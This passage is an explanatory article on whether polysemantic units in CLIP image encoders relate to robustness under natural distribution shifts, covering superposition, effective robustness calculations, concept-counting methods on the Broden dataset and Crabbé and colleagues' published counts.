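# Polysemanticity and robustness to natural distribution shifts

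## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". It computes the label through layers of neurons, small computing elements that each output one number per image. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute, have long studied what individual neurons stand for. Often a neuron responds to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic.

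Researchers who study robustness to natural distribution shifts measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when the pictures change, for example when a network trained on photographs has to label drawings. In October 2023, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues linked this subject to polysemanticity in *Robust Multimodal Models Have Outlier Features and Encode More Concepts*. They reported that a group of unusually robust image models encode more human concepts than ordinary ones and are highly polysemantic. In a November 2024 revision, they added a comparison group and withdrew the claim that the number of concepts is a sign of robustness.

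The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting a subtle visual property that cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

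If most neurons in a network are like this, the network might label unfamiliar images either more accurately or less accurately than one whose neurons each respond to fewer concepts. It might do better because a layer whose neurons each carry several concepts could hold more information about the picture, which would help when the usual cues are missing. It might do worse because the activation of 4e:55 alone doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car. A later layer has to combine that neuron with others, and a combination that worked on the training photographs may fail on new ones.

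### Units, concepts and features

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the usual geometric picture, in which a layer with *d* neurons turns each image into a list of *d* activations, and that list is a point in a *d*-dimensional activation space. Each neuron is one axis. A direction is any weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and one can measure how strongly an image activates it, as with a neuron. "Unit" means either a neuron or a direction. The result can depend on which of the two someone tests, as an example below shows.

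A concept is a property that people can name and label in data, such as "street", "knitted" or "pink". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any reusable piece of information, whether or not people have a word for it. The narrower sense fits the CLIP measurements because Crabbé and colleagues could test only for concepts that somebody had already labelled.

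"Feature" is the better word for the wider idea. It means a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not the property has a name. Olah and colleagues describe a feature that nobody had thought to look for. Some early neurons in InceptionV1 respond when one side of a small patch has a fine, busy pattern and the other side has a smooth one. The researchers think this helps the network find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. A count based on a list of human concepts would miss such a feature, even if it was very useful to the classifier.

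(One established term breaks this usage. An "outlier feature" is a component of an activation vector that is far larger than the average component. The name describes its size and implies nothing about its meaning.)

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one. Which concepts count as unrelated is a matter of judgement. For example, InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right. These are two views of the same thing, and Olah and colleagues don't count the neuron as polysemantic.

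Researchers described polysemanticity before circuits research made it well known. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention in the machine learning literature to Nguyen and colleagues in 2016, and notes that neuroscientists usually call it "mixed selectivity".

Barez and colleagues add a condition to the definition: a neuron is polysemantic only if changing its activation also changes the network's behaviour for each of the concepts involved. This is much harder to show. A neuron might respond to cars even if nothing later in the network uses that response. Most measurements of polysemanticity, including those on CLIP, show that neurons respond to several concepts but don't test whether the network uses those responses.

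Superposition is a different property from polysemanticity, though people often confuse the two. It means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions can contain at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Olah and colleagues introduced the term to describe what they saw in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects almost only cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. They suggested that this lets the network use fewer neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

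Polysemanticity describes what a unit responds to, whereas superposition describes how a layer's feature directions lie relative to each other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separate the two with an example of a layer that has two neurons and two features, "cat" and "car". In the simplest arrangement, the first neuron carries the cat feature and the second carries the car feature. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the cat direction becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the car direction becomes (−0.71, 0.71). A cat in the picture now raises both neurons, while a car raises the second neuron and lowers the first. Both neurons have become polysemantic, but the layer contains no superposition because the two directions are still at right angles. Measuring the activation along the cat direction therefore gives the exact value of the cat feature,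 whether or not there is a car.

With three features in the same two neurons the situation changes. The most even arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart. If the features have values *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, a measurement along the first direction gives

*f*₁ − ½*f*₂ − ½*f*₃

so the reading for the first feature is wrong whenever the other two are active and don't happen to cancel. That error is interference. Superposition can still be useful, because a later layer may be able to remove much of the error if few features are active at once. For this reason Shi and colleagues, following a definition by Prieto and co-workers, require two things before they speak of superposition: the directions overlap, and a single decoding procedure can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

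Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, because a layer with more features than neurons must have neurons that respond to several features. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a layer may have no more features than dimensions and still hold them along directions that are rotated relative to its neurons. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the network has enough neurons for every feature. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in any real trained network comes from superposition and how much comes from rotation or accidents of training.

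An argument that polysemantic networks should break down on new images because their features interfere is an argument about superposition, and a count of concepts per unit doesn't show that superposition is present. The count also depends on which units are tested. In the rotated example, a researcher would report two polysemantic units after testing the neurons, but two monosemantic ones after testing the cat and car directions in the same layer.

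Because neurons are often the wrong units to study, researchers have built tools to find better directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions. It selects these for each input from a set that is usually several times larger than the number of neurons. Many of the directions it finds are more monosemantic than neurons. But Barez and colleagues caution that SAEs can also find interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so finding them doesn't show which of the two properties a layer has.

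### CLIP and the classifiers people build from it

The robust models in question were trained with CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a method OpenAI published in 2021. Other groups have since trained their own versions on other data, and the name now refers to both the method and OpenAI's original models. CLIP models learn from images, mostly from the web, paired with their accompanying text, whereas an ordinary ImageNet classifier learns from photographs that each have one of 1,000 fixed labels.

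The model consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector called an embedding. In each training step, the encoders process a batch of *N* images and their *N* captions. The training program computes the similarity between every image embedding and every caption embedding, giving *N*² scores, *N* of which belong to true pairs. It then adjusts both encoders so that each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch, and each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other images. After many batches, the embeddings of pictures of knitted hats lie close to the embeddings of sentences about knitted hats.

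The result is not yet a classifier. There are several ways to make one, and they differ in how much ImageNet training they involve:

- A zero-shot classifier needs none. For each class one writes a short caption such as "a photo of a tabby cat" and passes it through the text encoder. A new image then gets the label whose embedding is most similar to its own. Stacked on top of each other, the class embeddings form a matrix of weights, so the zero-shot classifier amounts to a single linear layer on top of the image encoder, with weights that come from language.
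- For a linear probe, one freezes the image encoder and trains only a linear layer on its outputs, with labelled ImageNet photographs. The units inside the encoder stay exactly as they were.
- Fine-tuning continues the training of the image encoder itself on ImageNet, along with the linear layer. This changes the units.

Linear probing is easy to confuse with concept probing because both are called probing. A linear probe learns weights over a whole layer to do a task well. Concept probing, as Crabbé and colleagues use it, checks, one direction at a time, whether activation along that direction separates images that contain a concept from images that don't.

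Crabbé and colleagues compare zero-shot CLIP models with fine-tuned versions of the same models, and with networks of the same architecture trained only on ImageNet. They examine only the last layer of the image encoder, because its output is the classifier's only input.

### The five shifted test sets

A natural distribution shift is a difference between training and test data that comes from how people made and collected real images. It excludes added noise, and it excludes adversarial changes, where someone alters the pixels on purpose to fool the network. Results about one kind of robustness needn't carry over to the others. The CLIP study relies on five test sets, each of which reuses ImageNet classes but draws its pictures from elsewhere:

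- ImageNet-V2 holds new photographs that Recht and colleagues gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-R ("R" for renditions) shows the objects as paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures and the like.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings.
- ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues selected because an ImageNet-trained ResNet50, a standard network of moderate size, got them wrong.
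- ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects that paid workers took at home, with instructions to vary the background, the rotation of the object and the camera angle.

The five test sets differ greatly. ImageNet-V2 is very similar to the original, while the sketches lack colour and most texture. ImageNet-A was built to be hard for ImageNet-trained networks, so it may make any model with a different training history look more robust than it is. The study averages accuracy over all five, so a gain on sketches counts as much as an equal gain on odd camera angles.

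### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on the shifted sets is a poor measure of robustness, because a network that is better at ImageNet is usually better at everything nearby. Taori and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by plotting the two accuracies against each other for a large number of networks. Those trained on ImageNet fell close to a straight line, provided that both axes used the logit scale, where

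logit(*p*) = ln(*p*) − ln(1 − *p*).

This scale stretches out the regions near 0% and 100%, where a single percentage point is harder to gain. Some networks that had learnt from far more data lay above the line. Effective robustness is the height above it: a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ImageNet score. Crabbé and colleagues refitted the line to the same baseline networks for their five test sets and found a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of −1.49, with a correlation of 0.99. Written out,

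effective robustness = ACC(S) − logit⁻¹[0.76 × logit(ACC(I)) − 1.49]

where ACC(I) is accuracy on ImageNet, ACC(S) is average accuracy on the shifts, and logit⁻¹(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result back into a proportion.

OpenAI's CLIP model with a ResNet50 image encoder, used as a zero-shot classifier, labels 60% of ImageNet test images correctly. The logit of 0.60 is 0.405. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −1.18, whose inverse logit is about 0.23. So an ordinary network with this ImageNet score should get about 23% of the shifted images right. The CLIP model gets 44%, so its effective robustness is about 21 percentage points.

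Repeating the calculation for three other ResNet50 models shows what scores well on this measure. The accuracies and the last column come from Crabbé and colleagues, and the predictions follow from the formula. YFCC-15M is a public set of about 15 million captioned images, much smaller than OpenAI's.

| ResNet50 model | ImageNet | Predicted on shifts | Actual on shifts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
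| OpenAI CLIP, zero-shot | 60% | 23% | 44% | 21 points |
| OpenAI CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76% | 35% | 43% | 8 points |
| YFCC-15M CLIP, zero-shot | 32% | 11% | 18% | 7 points |
| Trained on ImageNet only | 70% | 30% | 30% | under 1 point |

Fine-tuning cuts the OpenAI model's effective robustness by more than half, but its accuracy on the shifted images falls only from 44% to 43%. Effective robustness drops mainly because the model's ImageNet accuracy rises by 16 points, which raises the accuracy expected of it on the shifted images. The YFCC-15M model has some effective robustness even though it is far less accurate on the shifted images than the plain ImageNet network (18% against 30%), so its effective robustness would be a bad reason to choose it for use on drawings. The measure is meant for the narrower purpose of finding models whose performance carries over from ImageNet unusually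 well, given their ImageNet accuracy.

The networks that define the line were trained on ImageNet, while a zero-shot CLIP model has had no training on the ImageNet task. Some of CLIP's 21 points may reflect the lack of that advantage on ImageNet as much as any special strength elsewhere.

### Indicator or cause

Two claims about polysemanticity and robustness are easy to confuse. The first is that polysemanticity indicates robustness, so you can expect a model whose units encode many concepts to have high effective robustness. The second is that polysemanticity causally affects robustness, so a network would handle shifted images better or worse if its units encoded more concepts and nothing else about it changed.

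Crabbé and colleagues argued for something close to the first. In 2023 they presented a large number of encoded concepts as a signature of robust models, and described the polysemantic units as a consequence of packing so many concepts into one layer. They hoped such signatures would let engineers diagnose robustness without shifted data to test on, which would be valuable because people who deploy a model seldom know in advance how its inputs will change. Engineers could use a signature this way without knowing why it works, but it would have to be absent from models that aren't robust, which the control group of 2024 was used to check.

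The causal claim needs other evidence, and either claim could be true without the other. Training on larger and more varied data might produce both robust models and polysemantic units. Polysemanticity would then be a good indicator of robustness, but making a network more polysemantic by hand would not improve its robustness. Polysemantic units might even do some harm that the benefits of varied data outweigh, in which case the most polysemantic models would still be the most robust. Separating these possibilities requires changing how many concepts the units encode while holding the data, the architecture and the ImageNet accuracy fixed. This is difficult because a training method that separates concepts usually also changes what the network learns. In its discussion of superposition, the survey by Shi and colleagues lists general improvements in robustness among the proposed benefits that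 remain unestablished.

The rotation example also limits what a causal claim could mean. If we rotate the activation space of an image encoder's last layer and rotate the linear classifier's weights to match, monosemantic neurons can become polysemantic, or the reverse, while every score for every image, familiar or not, stays the same. So the number of concepts each *neuron* in that layer encodes can't by itself make the model more or less robust. Crabbé and colleagues avoid this problem by testing directions derived from the classifier's weights, which rotate with the activation space. But anyone arguing that polysemanticity affects robustness at this layer has to point to a property that the rotation doesn't change, such as how many features the layer represents or how much their directions overlap.

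## How can one count the concepts that a unit encodes?

To count the concepts that a unit encodes, one needs pictures whose contents people have labelled and a rule for deciding when the unit encodes a label. Crabbé and colleagues took the pictures and the basic idea from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), a method for naming neurons. But they used a different rule and applied it to directions instead of neurons.

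### The Broden dataset

The pictures come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which Bau and colleagues put together from existing collections. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. These include scenes ("street"), objects ("flower"), parts of objects ("headboard"), materials ("metal"), textures ("swirly") and eleven colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

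Bau and colleagues merged synonyms and kept only labels with at least ten images, but some labels are still much rarer than others. The average scene label has 38 images and the average object label has 491. The average colour label has 59,250, because nearly every photograph contains a few pixels of most colours. Chance is a problem for the labels with few images, as discussed below.

### How the CLIP study assigns concepts to directions

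For each concept, Crabbé and colleagues take a set of images that contain it and an equal number that don't. They pass each image through the image encoder and record the last layer's activations as a vector *h*.

Next they choose the directions to test. The classifier on top of the encoder is a matrix *W* with one row for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and one column for each neuron in the layer. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition rewrites this matrix as a sum:

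*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v*ᵢ is a unit vector in the activation space, orthogonal to all the others. If an image's activation along *v*ᵢ rises, the 1,000 class scores change in the pattern *u*ᵢ, by an amount proportional to σᵢ. Activations therefore affect the class scores most strongly along the directions with the largest σᵢ. Crabbé and colleagues chose these directions to learn what information the classifier depends on.

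They then compute each image's projection onto every direction, *v*ᵢ · *h*, which is the image's activation along that direction. If a direction encodes "knitted", the knitted images should have higher projections than the others. Average precision measures this. To calculate it, one sorts the images from highest projection to lowest, finds the fraction of images that are knitted up to and including each knitted image, and averages these fractions.

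Here are two made-up directions, each tested on four knitted images (K) and four others (–):

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | K | K | – | K | K | – | – | – | |
| Fraction knitted so far | 1/1 | 2/2 | | 3/4 | 4/5 | | | | 0.89 |
| Direction B | K | K | K | – | – | K | – | – | |
| Fraction knitted so far | 1/1 | 2/2 | 3/3 | | | 4/6 | | | 0.92 |

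Crabbé and colleagues say that a direction encodes a concept if the direction's average precision for that concept is at least 0.9. So B encodes "knitted" and A doesn't, although each list has two pairs of images in the wrong order. Average precision gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list, and A's mistake is at rank 3.

Perfect separation gives a score of 1, and a direction unrelated to the concept gives about 0.5 when the sets are large. The cut-off of 0.9 is arbitrary, but Crabbé and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold at 0.85.

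Singular vectors have no natural sign, because replacing both *v*ᵢ with −*v*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ with −*u*ᵢ leaves *W* unchanged. If all the knitted images have the lowest projections on *v*ᵢ, that direction separates them perfectly, but its average precision is low. The published procedure doesn't mention checking the reverse order, so some concepts may fail the rule only because of the arbitrary sign the software returned.

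### Two ways to add up the results

The test gives a yes or no for every pair of a direction and a concept. Crabbé and colleagues summarise these answers in two numbers. Write AP(*i*, *c*) for the average precision of direction *i* on concept *c*, and *d* for the number of directions. Then

unique concept count = the number of concepts *c* with AP(*i*, *c*) ≥ 0.9 for at least one direction *i*

concepts per direction = (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*_d) / *d*

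where *N*ᵢ is the number of concepts *c* with AP(*i*, *c*) ≥ 0.9 for direction *i*.

The number of unique concepts describes how varied the information in the layer is. The study uses the number of concepts per direction as its proxy for polysemanticity. Olah and colleagues inspected images by hand for neuron 4e:55, but doing this for every direction of every model would have taken too long.

A layer can encode fewer unique concepts than another layer but more concepts per direction. Suppose a layer has ten directions that encode one concept each, with no overlap. It has 10 unique concepts and 1 concept per direction. In another layer, all ten directions encode the same five concepts, so it has 5 unique concepts and 5 concepts per direction. The second layer looks much more polysemantic even though it encodes half as many concepts.

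If *r* is the average number of directions that encode each encoded concept, then

concepts per direction = unique concept count × *r* / *d*

In the first layer this is 10 × 1 / 10 = 1, and in the second it is 5 × 10 / 10 = 5. A model can therefore score high on polysemanticity because it encodes many concepts or because it repeats the same ones in many directions. The average also doesn't show how the concepts are distributed across directions. If one direction encoded 50 concepts and the other nine encoded none, the average would still be 5.

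### What other measures count as one concept

Bau and colleagues test whether the places where a unit responds in an image match the places where people labelled a concept. They study convolutional networks, in which each unit produces a coarse map of activations across the image. For each unit, they find the level that its activation exceeds in only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They enlarge the map to the size of the image, mark the regions above that level, and score their overlap with the labelled regions by intersection over union. This is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over the images. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

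The threshold for counting a unit as a detector is low. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the labelled cats cover 3,000 and the two share 200, the score is 200 / 3,800, or about 0.05, and the unit counts as a cat detector. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold leaves the ranking of networks roughly the same. They also asked people to judge the labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier. For its last convolutional layer, the raters thought that 71% of the automatic labels fitted the images that activated the unit most, compared with 91% of labels written by people. For the first layer, they thought that 37% of the automatic labels fitted.

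A unit can match several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the one with the highest score. Their count of "unique detectors" is therefore similar to the unique concept count, and their method has no measure like concepts per direction. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit.

Other measures need no concept labels beyond the classes the network has to distinguish. The class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues adapted from neuroscience in 2018, compares a unit's average activation for its favourite class, *m*, with its average activation over all other classes, *o*:

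class selectivity = (*m* − *o*) / (*m* + *o*)

A unit's class selectivity is 1 if only one class activates it and 0 if all classes activate it equally. Semantic consistency, from Wang and colleagues' 2024 work on non-negative contrastive learning, is the share of the images activating a unit that belong to the most common class among them. Both measures use class labels in place of what *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls natural concepts.

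In 2025, Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score that needs no labels, for models such as CLIP that handle both images and text. They use a separate image encoder to compute how similar the images in each pair are, then average these similarities, giving the most weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. A concept here is a group of images with similar embeddings in the separate encoder, so the score depends on which encoder one chooses.

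Two imaginary neurons show how much the choice of measure matters. Each responds equally strongly to three of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and to nothing else. Neuron A responds to tabby, Persian and Siamese cats, and neuron B to tabby cats, sports cars and grand pianos. All classes have the same number of images.

| Measure | What counts as one concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision on Broden | Any label that passes 0.9 | 1 for "cat", more if parts of cats also pass | Up to 3, more if parts also pass |
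| Intersection over union | The best-scoring label | 1 | 1 |
| Class selectivity | A class | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Semantic consistency | A class | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Monosemanticity score | A group of similar images | High | Lower |

Most people would call A monosemantic and B polysemantic, but three of the five measures give both neurons the same score. Semantic consistency is low for both, because three breeds of cat count as three separate classes. Class selectivity is close to 1 for both, because the average over the other 999 classes is tiny when only two of them activate the neuron. With ten classes in total, class selectivity would be 0.64. So one can't compare class selectivity between datasets with different numbers of classes, and a high value doesn't show that a unit responds to only one thing.

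Similar problems arise in language models. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) call a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly activated neurons for more than one labelled class. They found that in GPT-2, an early language model, the sets of top neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. But under this rule, a neuron that responds to film reviews of any kind would count as polysemantic.

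### Related labels and missed concepts

The CLIP study's proxy is better suited to polysemanticity than class-based measures, since it allows several concepts per unit and isn't limited to ImageNet classes. But a polysemantic unit has to respond to *unrelated* concepts, and the count includes every label that passes, even related ones.

Concepts with different labels can still be related, so a direction that encodes many concepts isn't necessarily highly polysemantic. Crabbé and colleagues argue that it must be, because Broden has no duplicate concepts. But in both of OpenAI's zero-shot vision transformers that they tested in 2023, the direction most important to the classifier has "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated" as its top three concepts, which all describe surfaces with a fine, repeated pattern. In OpenAI's ResNet101 model, the top two are "moon bounce" and "inflatable bounce game",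 which are names for the same thing.

Many concepts also appear together. Photographs labelled "bedroom" usually contain a bed, and beds often have headboards, so a direction that separates bedrooms from other scenes may seem to encode "bedroom", "bed" and "headboard" at once. Counting groups of labels for things that look alike or usually occur together would give a better estimate of polysemanticity, but it would require deciding how similar two labels must be to belong to one group.

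The proxy can also be too low. Take neuron B again, which responds equally to cats, cars and pianos. When one tests it for "cat", the cat images share the top of the list with images from the other set that show a car or a piano. If these make up a fraction *q* of that set, and the set is large, the average precision is about

1 / (1 + *q*)

which is at least 0.9 only if *q* is at most about 11%. Suppose cars appear in 20% of the images without cats. The neuron then scores at most 0.83 on "cat" and fails, and it fails on "piano" for the same reason. If only 5% of the images without cars show a cat or a piano, it scores about 0.95 on "car" and passes. The test would report that this polysemantic neuron encodes a single concept, "car".

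Average precision also misses concepts that a unit encodes with mid-range activations. Haider and colleagues found that, in language models, different concepts often produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with limited overlap. If the same happens in image encoders, a concept in a middle range would fail the test because images of another concept would rank above its own.

### The choice of directions

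When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%.

In a zero-shot model, the singular vectors also depend on the text encoder. Rewording the class captions would change the classifier's weights and singular vectors, and possibly the counts, even if the image encoder stayed the same. In fine-tuned and ImageNet-only models, the classifier's weights come from training on labelled photographs. A difference in the counts between models could therefore come partly from the classifier, even where the image encoders hold similar information.

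To check this, Crabbé and colleagues repeated the unique concept count along individual neurons for OpenAI's zero-shot models and their fine-tuned versions. The zero-shot models still encoded more concepts than the fine-tuned ones, but the counts changed. The zero-shot ResNet50 had 507 unique concepts along the singular vectors and 395 along the neurons. The check didn't include the networks trained only on ImageNet. It also covered only the unique concept count, so we can't tell from it how much the number of concepts per direction depends on whether one uses singular vectors or neurons.

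The average number of concepts per direction also gives every direction equal weight. Crabbé and colleagues could remove the 80% of directions with the smallest σᵢ without much effect on the models' accuracy, so a model could have a high average because of concepts in directions that make little difference to the classifier's output.

### Concepts outside Broden

Bau and colleagues warn that a unit won't score well if Broden has no label for its concept. Even when a unit matches a label, that label may not be the best description. The program labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", while people had described it as "horizontal lines". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports another unit that the program labelled "chequered" and people labelled "windows".

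Broden consists almost entirely of photographs, and a direction that separates photographs of knitted things from other photographs may not do the same for drawings. The counts therefore measure which concepts a model encodes on fairly ordinary images, not whether it can still recognise them after a shift.

### Passing by luck

With few images per concept, some directions will pass by chance. Crabbé and colleagues don't state a minimum number of images per concept or say how they chose the images without the concept. They also don't estimate how many directions would pass by chance, so the calculation that follows is not theirs.

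Suppose one ranks five images of a concept (the positives) and five other images (the negatives) along a direction. There are 252 possible orders of positives and negatives, and only one puts all the positives first, so a direction unrelated to the concept separates them perfectly with probability 1/252. The embeddings of OpenAI's ResNet50 model have 1,024 dimensions, so about four of its directions would separate the images perfectly by chance. Eight of the 252 orders give an average precision of at least 0.9, so about 32 directions would reach that threshold by chance.

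If the study kept to Broden's own minimum of ten images, the problem is smaller but remains. With ten images on each side, 249 of the 184,756 possible orders reach 0.9, so for each concept of that size, about 1.4 of the 1,024 directions should reach 0.9 by chance. A single such direction is enough to add the concept to the unique concept count. If the directions were independent, a ten-image concept would have about a 75% chance of being counted even if the layer contained no information about it. For a concept with 38 images, the average for scenes, the chance is negligible.

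So luck could noticeably raise the unique concept count if many of Broden's labels are close to the minimum size. It would raise concepts per direction much less, because 1.4 extra passes add little across 1,024 directions unless hundreds of concepts are affected. Researchers could measure the effect by shuffling the labels and repeating the count. Without that check, it is safest to compare models whose layers have the same number of dimensions, because the expected number of extra passes is the same for each.

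## Are robust CLIP models more polysemantic?

Robust CLIP models encode more unique concepts than networks of the same architecture trained only on labelled ImageNet photographs. But some CLIP models that aren't robust encode as many concepts as some robust ones, so Crabbé and colleagues stopped treating the count as a sign of robustness. Whether robust CLIP models are also more polysemantic than ordinary classifiers is still unknown, because they report the number of concepts per direction only for zero-shot models.

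### The counts of October 2023

The first version of the study, *Robust multimodal models have outlier features* (2023), covers 12 robust zero-shot models with four backbones (image encoder architectures). Two are convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ResNet101, with about 50 and 101 layers. The other two are vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which cut the image into square patches 16 or 32 pixels wide and process them all together.

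The models also differ in their training data. OpenAI never released its training set. Besides YFCC-15M, the public sets are CC-12M (about 12 million captioned images), LAION-400M (about 400 million), LAION-2B (about 2 billion), and DataComp, another large web dataset.

Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 12 models on ImageNet for ten passes through the training photographs. For each backbone, they also took one network trained only on ImageNet. They then counted the Broden concepts that at least one direction of the last layer encodes:

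| Backbone | CLIP training data | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | OpenAI | 507 | 311 | 418 |
| ResNet50 | YFCC-15M | 652 | 602 | 418 |
| ResNet50 | CC-12M | 647 | 584 | 418 |
| ResNet101 | OpenAI | 489 | 323 | 397 |
| ResNet101 | YFCC-15M | 604 | 568 | 397 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 702 | 555 | 635 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 672 | 574 | 635 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 733 | 582 | 635 |
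| ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 701 | 527 | 635 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 689 | 557 | 559 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 676 | 550 | 559 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 672 | 527 | 559 |

In every row, the zero-shot model encodes the most concepts. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, for example, encodes 689 of Broden's 1,197 concepts as a zero-shot model and 557 after fine-tuning, while the ImageNet-only network encodes 559. Across the table, zero-shot models encode 36 to 196 more concepts than their fine-tuned versions and 37 to 234 more than the ImageNet-only networks. From this, Crabbé and colleagues concluded that the "increased amount of concepts encoded in zero-shot models is another signature of ER" (effective robustness).

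The same table contains evidence against that conclusion. Fine-tuned models keep some of their effective robustness and ImageNet-only networks have almost none, so a signature of robustness should be stronger in the fine-tuned models. But nine of the 12 fine-tuned models encode fewer concepts than the ImageNet-only network with the same backbone. For example, OpenAI's ResNet50 has 8 points of effective robustness after fine-tuning and encodes 311 concepts, while the ImageNet-only ResNet50 has less than 1 point and encodes 418.

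Among CLIP models, those that encode more concepts are also not always more robust. The zero-shot ResNet50 trained on YFCC-15M encodes 145 more concepts than OpenAI's, but its effective robustness is only 7 points, compared with 21 for OpenAI's.

When testing a single model of unknown robustness, no cut-off for the count would accept all 12 zero-shot models and reject the 16 other networks in the table. A cut-off of 489, the highest that accepts every zero-shot model, would also accept 12 of the other networks. A cut-off of 640 would reject all 16, but also three of the zero-shot models, including OpenAI's ResNet50. The count separates the groups cleanly only if the model can be compared with a fine-tuned or ImageNet-only network that has the same backbone. Even then, it would still rank many fine-tuned models below the less robust ImageNet-only ones.

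The difference in concept counts between zero-shot and fine-tuned models depends partly on the choice of units. Along the singular vectors, OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet50 encodes 196 more concepts than its fine-tuned version. Along individual neurons, it encodes only 64 more (395 against 331). The difference falls from 166 to 58 for ResNet101, from 147 to 98 for ViT-B/16 and from 132 to 110 for ViT-B/32. Testing neurons instead of directions taken from the classifier therefore removes about two-thirds of the difference in the ResNets, but less in the vision transformers.

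### Which concepts do the models share?

A higher count could mean that a zero-shot model encodes everything the other two do and more, or largely different concepts. Crabbé and colleagues compared the lists for OpenAI's models and found that most concepts are common to all three types. The zero-shot, fine-tuned and ImageNet-only versions of ViT-B/16 share 516 concepts. The three ResNet101 versions share 237, the smallest overlap among the four backbones.

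The zero-shot models also encode some concepts that neither of the other two does. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 has 77 of these, or 11% of its total, and the zero-shot ResNet50 has 105, or 21%. Most of the concepts in fine-tuned models also appear in the zero-shot models they came from.

Fine-tuning ViT-B/16 appears to remove more than just the concepts that are useless for telling the ImageNet classes apart. The fine-tuned model encodes 555 concepts, 516 of them in the shared core, so it can share at most 39 with the zero-shot model alone. The zero-shot model shares 109 concepts with exactly one of the other two networks, so the ImageNet-only network must encode at least 70 of these that the fine-tuned model doesn't. A network can evidently acquire these 70 concepts from ImageNet training alone, yet fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered their scores below the cut-off.

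Some concepts may have scored just above 0.9 before fine-tuning and just below it afterwards. The count treats a fall from 0.91 to 0.89 the same as a complete loss of the concept, so the drop of 147 concepts may overstate how much information the layer lost.

### Between the zero-shot and the fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning lowers both the concept count and effective robustness. To see whether they fall together, Crabbé and colleagues built intermediate models with a method called Wise-FT, which Wortsman and co-workers had developed to make fine-tuned models more robust. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for all the weights of the fine-tuned one, an intermediate model has the weights

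θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0.3, for example, each weight has moved 30% of the way towards its fine-tuned value. One might expect such mixtures to classify badly, since nobody trained them, but they work well.

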